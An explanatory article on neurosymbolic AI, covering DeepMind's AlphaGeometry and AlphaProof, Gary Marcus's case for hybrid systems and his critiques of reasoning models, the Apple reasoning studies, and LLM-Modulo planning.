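# Gary Marcus and the neurosymbolic case for combining language models with symbolic search

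## What neurosymbolic AI is, and how AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof work

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are tuned by training on examples. A large language model (LLM), the core of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network trained to predict text. A symbolic system is a program, such as a logic engine or a Python interpreter, that applies explicit rules to variables and structured statements. For example, given that AB is parallel to CD and CD is parallel to EF, a geometry engine derives that AB is parallel to EF, whatever the lines are. A neural network isn't guaranteed to apply a rule correctly in every case, but it can often guess well where nobody has written a rule.

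Symbolic search means exploring many sequences of explicit steps, under rules that determine which steps are legal. Hard problems usually take many steps, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each one. A game with 30 legal moves at each turn has 810,000 possible continuations after four turns. Mathematics is harder to search because a proof may bring in any new object at any point. One remedy is to let a neural network suggest which steps look promising while the rules keep every step legal. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way.

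The word "neurosymbolic" has two senses. In the narrow sense, it describes a system designed around explicit reasoning. In the wide sense, it describes any model that calls code or runs inside ordinary software, which includes most current chatbots. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two theorem provers from Google DeepMind, are neurosymbolic in the narrow sense.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, argues that AI cannot become general without explicit symbolic machinery. In *AlphaGeometry2* (2025), a review of DeepMind's geometry work, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof "flagship examples" of successful neurosymbolic AI.

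### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry proves theorems of plane geometry, and Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, described it in the journal Nature. Its input is a problem in a small formal language, with statements such as "these three points lie on one line". It then runs a loop:

1. A deduction engine derives every fact it can from the premises. If the theorem is among them, the proof is finished.
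2. If the engine runs out of new facts first, a language model reads the problem and writes one extra construction, such as a new point.
3. The engine adds the construction to the diagram and starts deducing again.

For example, the task might be to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine makes no useful deductions from the three points it has, so the language model proposes a fourth, D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

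The engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". The other does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. It writes each equality as a linear equation and solves the whole set by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations. For example, it gets b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since b and d are each half of a + c. The parts pass new facts back and forth until neither can add any, which usually takes seconds.

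The need to invent extra points had held back automated geometry since the 1950s, and few proofs existed in a form that a network could learn from. Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the symbolic engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the smallest set of premises that its proof required. Some proofs needed points that don't appear in the conclusion. In one case, the conclusion is that HA is perpendicular to BC, but the proof also uses points D and E. The training data presents such points as constructions for the prover to invent. This method produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 million of them with at least one invented point. The language model, which is small by current standards at 151 million parameters, was trained entirely on the symbolic engine's output, without any human proofs.

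Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, kept the loop but rebuilt most of its parts. They extended the formal language to moving points and linear equations, so that it covered 88% of geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, up from 66%. They rewrote the core of the engine in C++ and made it over 300 times faster. They also replaced the small language model with several models from Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, which drive parallel searches that share the facts the engine has proved.

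### AlphaProof

AlphaProof handles the rest of olympiad mathematics, working in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method in Nature more than a year after the system's first results. A Lean proof advances by "tactics", short commands that change the list of things still to prove, and Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply. To show that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes P and Q, and another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P, each of which follows immediately from the assumption.

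A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof and produces two things: a set of tactics to try, and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search in the style of AlphaZero uses both. At each state *s* it follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a|s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here Q estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. It equals 1 when one step remains and shrinks by a constant factor for each additional step. The second term favours tactics that the network scores highly and the search has seldom tried, where π is the network's score for the tactic and N counts earlier visits. The factors c and τ set how much weight this term gets. When a tactic splits a goal into several, all of them must be proved, so the search starts with the one that seems hardest.

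AlphaProof needed a huge stock of problems to start from, because mathematics has no equivalent of the opening position from which AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. Hubert and colleagues got these problems by autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. A Gemini model turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong but still usable, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. The network first trained on code, mathematical text and steps from human-written Lean proofs. The system then trained by reinforcement learning, attempting the 80 million statements and learning from each proof or disproof that Lean accepted. This main phase took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on one TPU, Google's AI chip, with the work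 spread over thousands of chips.

When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it trains further on that problem and variants of it. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of these variants, including simpler cases, generalizations, and possible lemmas, and the reinforcement learning loop works through them alongside the original until it finds a proof. On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes per problem, 43.7% with twelve TPU-hours, and 58.3% after 500 TPU-days of this extra training. Even then, it solved only about a fifth of the combinatorics problems, compared with nearly three quarters of those in algebra and number theory.

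### The olympiad results

DeepMind ran both systems on the six problems of the 2024 IMO. They solved four with full marks, scoring 28 points out of 42, which earns a silver medal and is one point below gold. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof took two to three days on each of the three it solved, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

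The systems relied on experts to translate the problems into formal language by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that..."). For each of these, an ordinary LLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof then filtered out wrong ones. Hubert and colleagues found that it quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 but only 7% for Problem 6.

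Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry2 on the 45 geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 IMO contests, which became 50 when translated into the system's formal language. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50, and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27. They put the average gold medallist's score at 40.9.

### Which half does the work

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry's components on a set of 30 IMO problems. The deduction engine alone solved 14. With GPT-4, a general LLM of the time, proposing extra points for the diagram, it solved 15, and with hand-written rules for adding points it solved 18. The full system, with its specially trained language model, solved 25, eleven more than the engine alone. GPT-4 without the engine solved none. On these figures, neither the deduction engine nor a language model gets far alone.

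Later work without a neural network makes the network look less necessary. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revisits a technique that Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited the technique with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, nearly all within five seconds on a laptop. The total rose to 21 when they ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's own deduction engine, and to 27 alongside the whole of AlphaGeometry.

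*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with HAGeo, a program that calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for notable points, such as one where three lines cross or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a few of these points and reruns the engine, up to 4,096 times. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. Adding points at random solved 25, which casts even more doubt on how much AlphaGeometry's language model contributes.

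| System | Neural network? | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules | No | 18 |
| Engine with Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Faster engine with random points (Duan and colleagues) | No | 25 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

Duan and colleagues say AlphaGeometry's score should be 24, because they found that a step in one of its published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. A symbolic engine can make such errors if the code that implements its rules is faulty.

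They also built a harder set of 409 problems. With a comparable number of attempts, HAGeo solved 263 of these, random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177. The comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaGeometry, which ran with a much narrower search than in the Nature paper to fit the time limit on one machine. HAGeo's engine is also about twenty times faster, so some of its lead comes from engineering. Still, success in olympiad geometry seems to come mostly from a good deduction engine and many quick attempts, and a trained network is one of several ways to choose what to attempt. The case for the network is stronger in AlphaGeometry2, which solves 42 of the 50 problems, while its engine alone solves 16. Duan and colleagues did not test HAGeo against AlphaGeometry2 on the harder set.

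Chervonyi and colleagues asked their language models to write whole proofs without the symbolic engine. Most individual steps were sound, but the models produced no complete proof.

AlphaProof divides the work differently. Its network has to find the proof, while Lean checks each step and supplies some automatic tactics, such as a solver for linear arithmetic. Training the network also reduced the amount of search needed. Hubert and colleagues report that the final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations per problem, a rate that early versions could not reach even with vastly more simulations.

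### What the geometry system cannot do

In their review, Davis and Marcus admired AlphaGeometry2 but objected to calling it a gold medallist. Contestants read the problems in English or their own language, whereas people had translated the problems for the machine. When DeepMind tried automatic translation, it succeeded on only 30 of the 50 problems, so a system that started from the English text could have solved at most 60%. Chervonyi and colleagues now report success on 33 of the 44 problems that the system's language can express, which would raise the maximum to 66% of all 50.

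The more serious complaint is about the program's narrow range. Its formal language could not express six of the 50 problems, because they involve such things as inequalities or a variable number of points. Davis and Marcus pointed out that many basic geometric ideas never come up at the IMO, so DeepMind had no reason to include them. As a result, the program cannot express some questions that a good high-school student would answer easily, even though it beats most medallists on olympiad problems. They wrote that they had no idea whether extending it would be feasible or would mean starting again. They liked that it was built from many specialized modules, several of them conventional software, and thought future AI would need more of that.

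### AlphaProof Nexus

By 2026 several groups had built their own Lean provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate contest. DeepMind applied AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, to open research problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open problems left by Paul Erdős and collaborators. It solved 9, two of which had been open for 56 years, at a few hundred dollars of computing per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

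In Nexus, a general LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, directs the process. It writes a proof in Lean with gaps, reads the error messages, and revises. The full version adds a shared pool of partial proofs, which other LLM calls rank by how promising they look, and it can send any gap to the earlier AlphaProof. On one Erdős problem, AlphaProof filled every gap but one. The LLM judged the last gap too big and broke it into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof also proved.

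Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions of the system on the 9 solved problems. The bare loop of LLM and Lean, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, solved all 9. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none, though it ran without the extra training on variants that it had relied on at the 2024 olympiad. Swapping in smaller Gemini models also brought the score to zero. The test is biased because it covers only problems that the full version had already solved, and nobody knows how the bare loop would have done on the other 344. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

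The bare loop is still neurosymbolic, because Lean checks every line. In failed attempts, the LLM often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma or cited results that do not exist. Lean accepted neither as a proof. But the specially trained prover and its tree search have become optional. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops", and they expect the full version's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as LLMs improve.

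## Marcus's argument, and his criticism of o1 and o3

Marcus's case for hybrids predates the language models he now criticizes. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book about human cognition, he argued that minds need three things that most neural networks of the time lacked. The first is operations over variables, such as y = x + 2, which works for any number x, including numbers nobody has tried. The second is structured representations, in which parts combine into larger wholes, as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. The third is records of individuals, kept separate from knowledge about kinds. For example, knowing that the neighbour's dog is at the vet requires a record of that one dog, which changes when the dog comes home, separate from the general knowledge that dogs bark.

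### Why a rule reaches further than a fitted function

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrates the point about variables with a network trained to copy binary numbers. The training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010, 1000 and 1010, each paired with itself. People quickly see that the output equals the input, so they answer 1111 when given 1111. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network whose layers pass weighted sums forward, copies new even numbers correctly but typically turns 1111 into 1110.

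The cause lies in how such a network learns. After each example, training changes the weight on the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

where x is the value that unit *i* sends, δ measures the error at unit *j*, and η is a small constant. An even number ends in 0, so the last input is 0 in every example and the weights leading out of it never move from their random starting values. The last output should also be 0 in every example, so the network learns to produce 0 there regardless. Copying the other three digits teaches it nothing about the fourth, which has weights of its own. The rule f(x) = x has no such gap, because it mentions no particular digit.

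Marcus found that adding layers or units did not help, though he notes that the outcome depends on how the problem is set up. A network that received each number as a single quantity and multiplied it by one weight would learn a weight of 1 and get odd numbers right. Transformers, the networks behind LLMs, apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they do not directly inherit this failure. Marcus claims more broadly that neural networks handle cases like their training examples well but are poor at out-of-distribution generalization, which means handling cases that differ in kind. Babies seem to have this ability early. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds who had heard patterns like "la ta ta" recognized the same pattern in new syllables.

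### Four steps to robust AI

The aim of the 2020 paper was "robust" AI, which can apply what it knows reliably across a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult can. Marcus named four prerequisites:

1. A hybrid architecture that combines large-scale learning with symbol manipulation. Operations over variables do not by themselves explain how anything is learned, so he wanted neural networks as well.
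2. A large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, such as the fact that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle.
3. Mechanisms that can reason with that knowledge efficiently.
4. Cognitive models, meaning an internal account of which people and things exist in a situation, what they are like and how they relate, which the system updates as events unfold.

Marcus used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, as an example of a system without a cognitive model. Given a text in which the narrator had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". The answer was a location, as the question required, but Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no record of where these clothes were. By contrast, Cyc, a decades-long project to write common sense in logic, could reason about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after programmers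 had encoded it by hand.

### The essay of July 2024

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) applied this argument to DeepMind's olympiad results a few days after DeepMind announced them. He compared an LLM to a multiplication table, which is little help beyond the entries it holds. He conceded that LLMs generalize a little, but said they do best on material they were trained on. One example was an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died, because the surgeon is the boy's mother. When the statistician Colin Fraser changed the story so that the mother was dead, ChatGPT still answered "his mother".

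Marcus thought the deepest problem with LLMs was that they "literally can't sanity-check their own work". This left the choice of abandoning them or using them as components of larger systems that reason better, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. The year before, Marcus and Doug Lenat, Cyc's founder, had recommended using symbolic systems to check LLMs' answers and steer them towards correct ones. Marcus saw DeepMind's results as proof that neural networks and symbols combine well, an idea that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, had long dismissed.

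He ended with a much stronger claim: "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable and flexible as people across most intellectual tasks. Marcus thought that to reach it, hybrids would also need a body of knowledge and a way to build cognitive models from text and video. DeepMind's systems had been able to skip building such models because they relied on human translators.

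The olympiad results are good evidence that hybrids work, at least in mathematics, where Lean can check any proof exactly. No comparable program can check a medical diagnosis or a business plan. But the results provide little evidence that hybrids are necessary, because other designs might also work. If anything, HAGeo's results in geometry cast doubt on the need for the neural component.

The claim of necessity therefore rests on the older argument about generalization and on the lack of a known alternative. In 2020 Marcus called symbol manipulation "the only machinery that we know of" for handling abstract knowledge reliably, which allows that someone may find another. He also accepted that a neural network could in principle implement symbol manipulation internally, so an LLM that learned to do this in training would meet his condition without a separate symbolic engine. This makes LLMs'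 failures important evidence, and Marcus drew on two Apple studies of them.

### o1 and the kiwi problem

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early "reasoning model", which is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. A month later, Marcus argued in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* that o1 had the same weakness as earlier LLMs. It did worse as multiplication problems grew longer, and planning tests by Subbarao Kambhampati's group showed a similar decline. He called neurosymbolic AI "likely a necessary condition" for progress, a more cautious claim than he made in July.

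His main evidence was the first Apple study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called NoOp in which each question contains a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

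In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but the smaller model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
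|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weak, because the strongest models' scores hardly changed and critics argued that the declines are not statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this conclusion under the critics' assumptions.

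The irrelevant statements are much better evidence for Marcus, since they lowered even o1-preview's score by nearly 19 points. A few of these questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" several of each, and a careful person might wonder whether to count the donated ones. The kiwi question, however, is not ambiguous. Still, o1-preview's score fell far less than the small models' scores did, even though it had no symbolic engine. The study therefore shows a real weakness in the LLMs of 2024, but one that further training can reduce.

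### o3 and the ARC puzzles

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, along with a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized answers are of little use. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet noted that GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2024).

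The next day Marcus, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, called the best results "truly impressive" but doubted that they meant much for AGI. OpenAI had shown the model working only on mathematics, coding and puzzles, where a company can generate practice problems in bulk, and not on open-ended problems. Nobody outside the company had tested it broadly. It was also very expensive, and he cited an estimate of about $1,000 per call. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the successor test, puts the cost at about $20,000 per puzzle at the top setting and $200 at the lower one.

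In a follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus objected that o3 had trained on public ARC examples, whereas a person needs only the few in the puzzle itself. He accepted that the rules allowed this, but said OpenAI's presentation had obscured it. OpenAI had not tested the model without that training. Its chart also made the jump from o1 to o3 look larger by leaving out earlier results, including one from an MIT laboratory that fell about halfway between the two.

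These are good reasons not to call o3 AGI, and Chollet did not call it that either. They are weaker evidence that o3 could not handle novelty, because the scored puzzles were not in the public set. Training on public examples could teach the format and common types of rule, but not the answers.

Later results supported the caution. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the original test at its low setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, neither setting scored above 3%, while people averaged 60%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a public contest had reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025. The contest limits computing power and excludes commercial models that run over the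 internet, so the result shows that AI could score at least 24% by then, but it doesn't measure the leading models in late 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The second Apple study tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size the experimenters could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. If T(*n*) is the number of moves needed, then T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. The same method works for any number of disks, but five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

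In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each size. The models did well on small towers, but their accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm to follow did not help. They also mostly failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

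In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus saw this as the pattern he had described since 1998, in which neural networks succeed on problems close to their training data but fail on those further from it. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, which is a stricter standard than matching people.

The best-known rebuttal was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that Apple specified, so the models had scored zero on impossible problems. Long Hanoi solutions could exceed the models' output limits, and models sometimes stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long. Small errors also compound. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability *p*, it gets *T* tokens right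 with probability *p* to the power *T*. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens. A model that errs once in a thousand tokens would finish without a mistake only about 8% of the time, even if its method were correct.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. His comment had begun as a joke and was written largely by Anthropic's Claude. Marcus emphasized this, along with the comment's mathematical errors, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

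Some of the rebuttal is correct, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. But output limits do not explain the main result. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and the first error typically came at around move 40. Accumulated slips may explain part of the Hanoi collapse, but they are a poor explanation for failure on an 11-move river crossing. The study also contains evidence against Marcus, who had said that LLMs could not correct their own errors without an outside checker. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the models often tried wrong solutions before finding the right one, so they could evidently correct some of their own errors.

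In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called solving the puzzle with code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. If "neurosymbolic" is used in this wide sense, his claim about AGI is easy to accept, but it is hardly a criticism of LLM companies, whose products already write and run code. In the narrow sense, which describes AlphaGeometry, the claim is more controversial, and Lawsen's result does not support it because the LLM wrote the general rule itself. Marcus added that a model can reproduce a famous program without understanding it. That is a fair objection to using the Tower of Hanoi as a test, though it weakens the puzzle as evidence for either side.

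In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a blog post on Marcus's essay, Willison cared less about whether the models would lead to AGI than about whether they were useful. He already found them useful, especially when combined with tools.

### How his predictions have held up

In the July 2024 essay, Marcus wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau, had no "killer app", and would "soon flame out". He fully expected the bubble to begin to burst within 12 months. It did not, though investors may yet lose money. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026.

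The plateau, if there was one, did not last either. Five months after the essay, Marcus credited o3 with "major advances" on ARC and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026, according to Todd, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath. In June 2025 Marcus approvingly quoted an engineer's remark that LLMs are "decent solvers of already solved problems". But a simple loop between an LLM and Lean was enough to solve the nine open Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved.

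Two items on his 2024 list have held up better: hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, and what he called "boneheaded errors". Todd criticizes Marcus for publishing lists of failures that later models solve. Marcus had answered this in advance, writing that new systems fix some examples but people can always find new variations that a given system gets wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models now answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, much as Todd would expect. When a model has to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question, the average for those five falls to 86%. This is the unreliability that Marcus describes, though at a much lower rate than in 2024. But 73% of the wrong answers come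 from errors in visual perception, not failures to apply a rule, and a logic engine would not obviously fix them.

Hallucination rates vary widely among the leading models. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Of the questions they failed to answer correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. A model could get a low rate by declining too often, so the rate alone does not show which model is more useful. Argon's 4% is still hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that LLMs have no inherent way to check themselves, but the rates for Astra and Opus 5.5 show that confident guessing remains common in leading models.

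## Other neurosymbolic researchers and their proposals

Marcus holds that general AI needs symbolic machinery, but researchers who agree with him differ about where to put it. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted the options into six types in 2020, and Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*, analysed his scheme. Four of the types matter here:

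- **Type 1:** an ordinary neural network whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as words. A plain LLM belongs here.
- **Type 2:** a symbolic search program that consults a neural network, as AlphaProof's tree search does.
- **Type 3:** a network and a symbolic program that do different jobs and exchange results. AlphaGeometry fits best here.
- **Type 6:** a neural network that carries out true symbolic reasoning internally.

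Type 1 is a very broad use of the word "neurosymbolic", and d'Avila Garcez (2025) excludes it in *Neurosymbolic AI*. He counts an LLM as neurosymbolic once it writes code that a computer executes, but not merely because it reads and writes symbols or runs on software written in Python. His definition is therefore close to the wide sense of the term, although his own research is much narrower.

### Logic inside the network

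D'Avila Garcez distinguishes hybrid systems, which connect separate modules, from integrated ones, which build logic into the network's structure or training. One way to integrate a rule is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}$$

The first term measures errors on the training examples, and the second measures how badly the network's outputs break the rule, with λ setting how much the rule counts. Some systems measure how badly a rule is broken by giving statements truth values from 0 to 1. In one standard scheme, "if A then B" has the truth value min(1, 1 − a + b), where a and b are the values for A and B. If a network gives 0.9 to "this is a cat" and 0.2 to "this is an animal", the rule that cats are animals has a value of 0.3, and the penalty is the shortfall of 0.7.

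Vaishak Belle and Marcus (2026) warn in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a review of the field, that a network penalized for breaking rules during training may still break them afterward, or may learn something other than what its designers intended.

D'Avila Garcez also wants to extract rules from trained networks, reason with them, and put the results back into the networks. For example, a network might learn from pictures which of two towers is taller. The extracted rule would be that if X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z, then X exceeds Z. The network's training covers a limited number of towers, but the rule applies to towers of any height and to numbers. It also stays exact over many steps, whereas a network's small errors add up.

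D'Avila Garcez measures an extracted rule's "fidelity", meaning how closely it matches the network's behaviour, but a rule with high fidelity also reproduces the network's mistakes. He calls rule extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as LLMs. He proposes instead to extract knowledge from small parts of a network while it is still learning.

### LLM-Modulo

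Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University leaves the LLM as it is and surrounds it with checkers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop:

1. The LLM reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. It converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. The checkers examine the plan. Some test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others judge style, and these can themselves be LLMs.
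4. If all the correctness checkers accept the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller gathers the objections into a new prompt and the LLM tries again.

The correctness checkers must be sound, meaning they never accept a wrong plan. People help describe the domain and clarify the problem, but they take no part in the loop itself, because someone who keeps prompting until a plan looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

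Kambhampati and colleagues did not trust LLMs to check answers. When they had GPT-4 criticize its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, in which connected points need different colours, its results got worse because it rejected some correct answers. They also disliked the simpler design in which an LLM only translates a problem for a conventional solver. A solver accepts only what its formal language can express, whereas a loop can include another checker, such as one for a travel budget, without any change to the rest.

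The loop's success depends on the LLM, because the plan validator can reject bad plans but the LLM still has to come up with a good one. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. With a validator in the loop, LLMs solved 82% of these problems within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10% on "Mystery Blocksworld", the same puzzle with the names of its objects and actions disguised.

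### The planning tests, from o1 to Gemini 3.1

Disguising the names in a puzzle leaves its logic unchanged, so it doesn't affect a conventional planner, but it should hurt a system that relies on remembering similar plans. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on ordinary problems and on the disguised "Mystery" version soon after the model's release. The best earlier LLM had solved 62.6% of the 600 ordinary problems, and none had reached 5% on the Mystery version. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, to rule out help from the training data, it still solved 37.3%.

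o1-preview did much worse on long plans, solving 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also had trouble recognizing unsolvable problems. Out of 100, it identified 27 and wrote complete plans for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in the 600-problem sets in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds or more.

Putting o1-preview in a loop with a validator raised its score on the long problems to 98.2% within seven rounds, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, the loop raised the score from 12.7% to 43.6%. These are strong results for LLM-Modulo, and they depended on o1 producing far better plans than earlier models.

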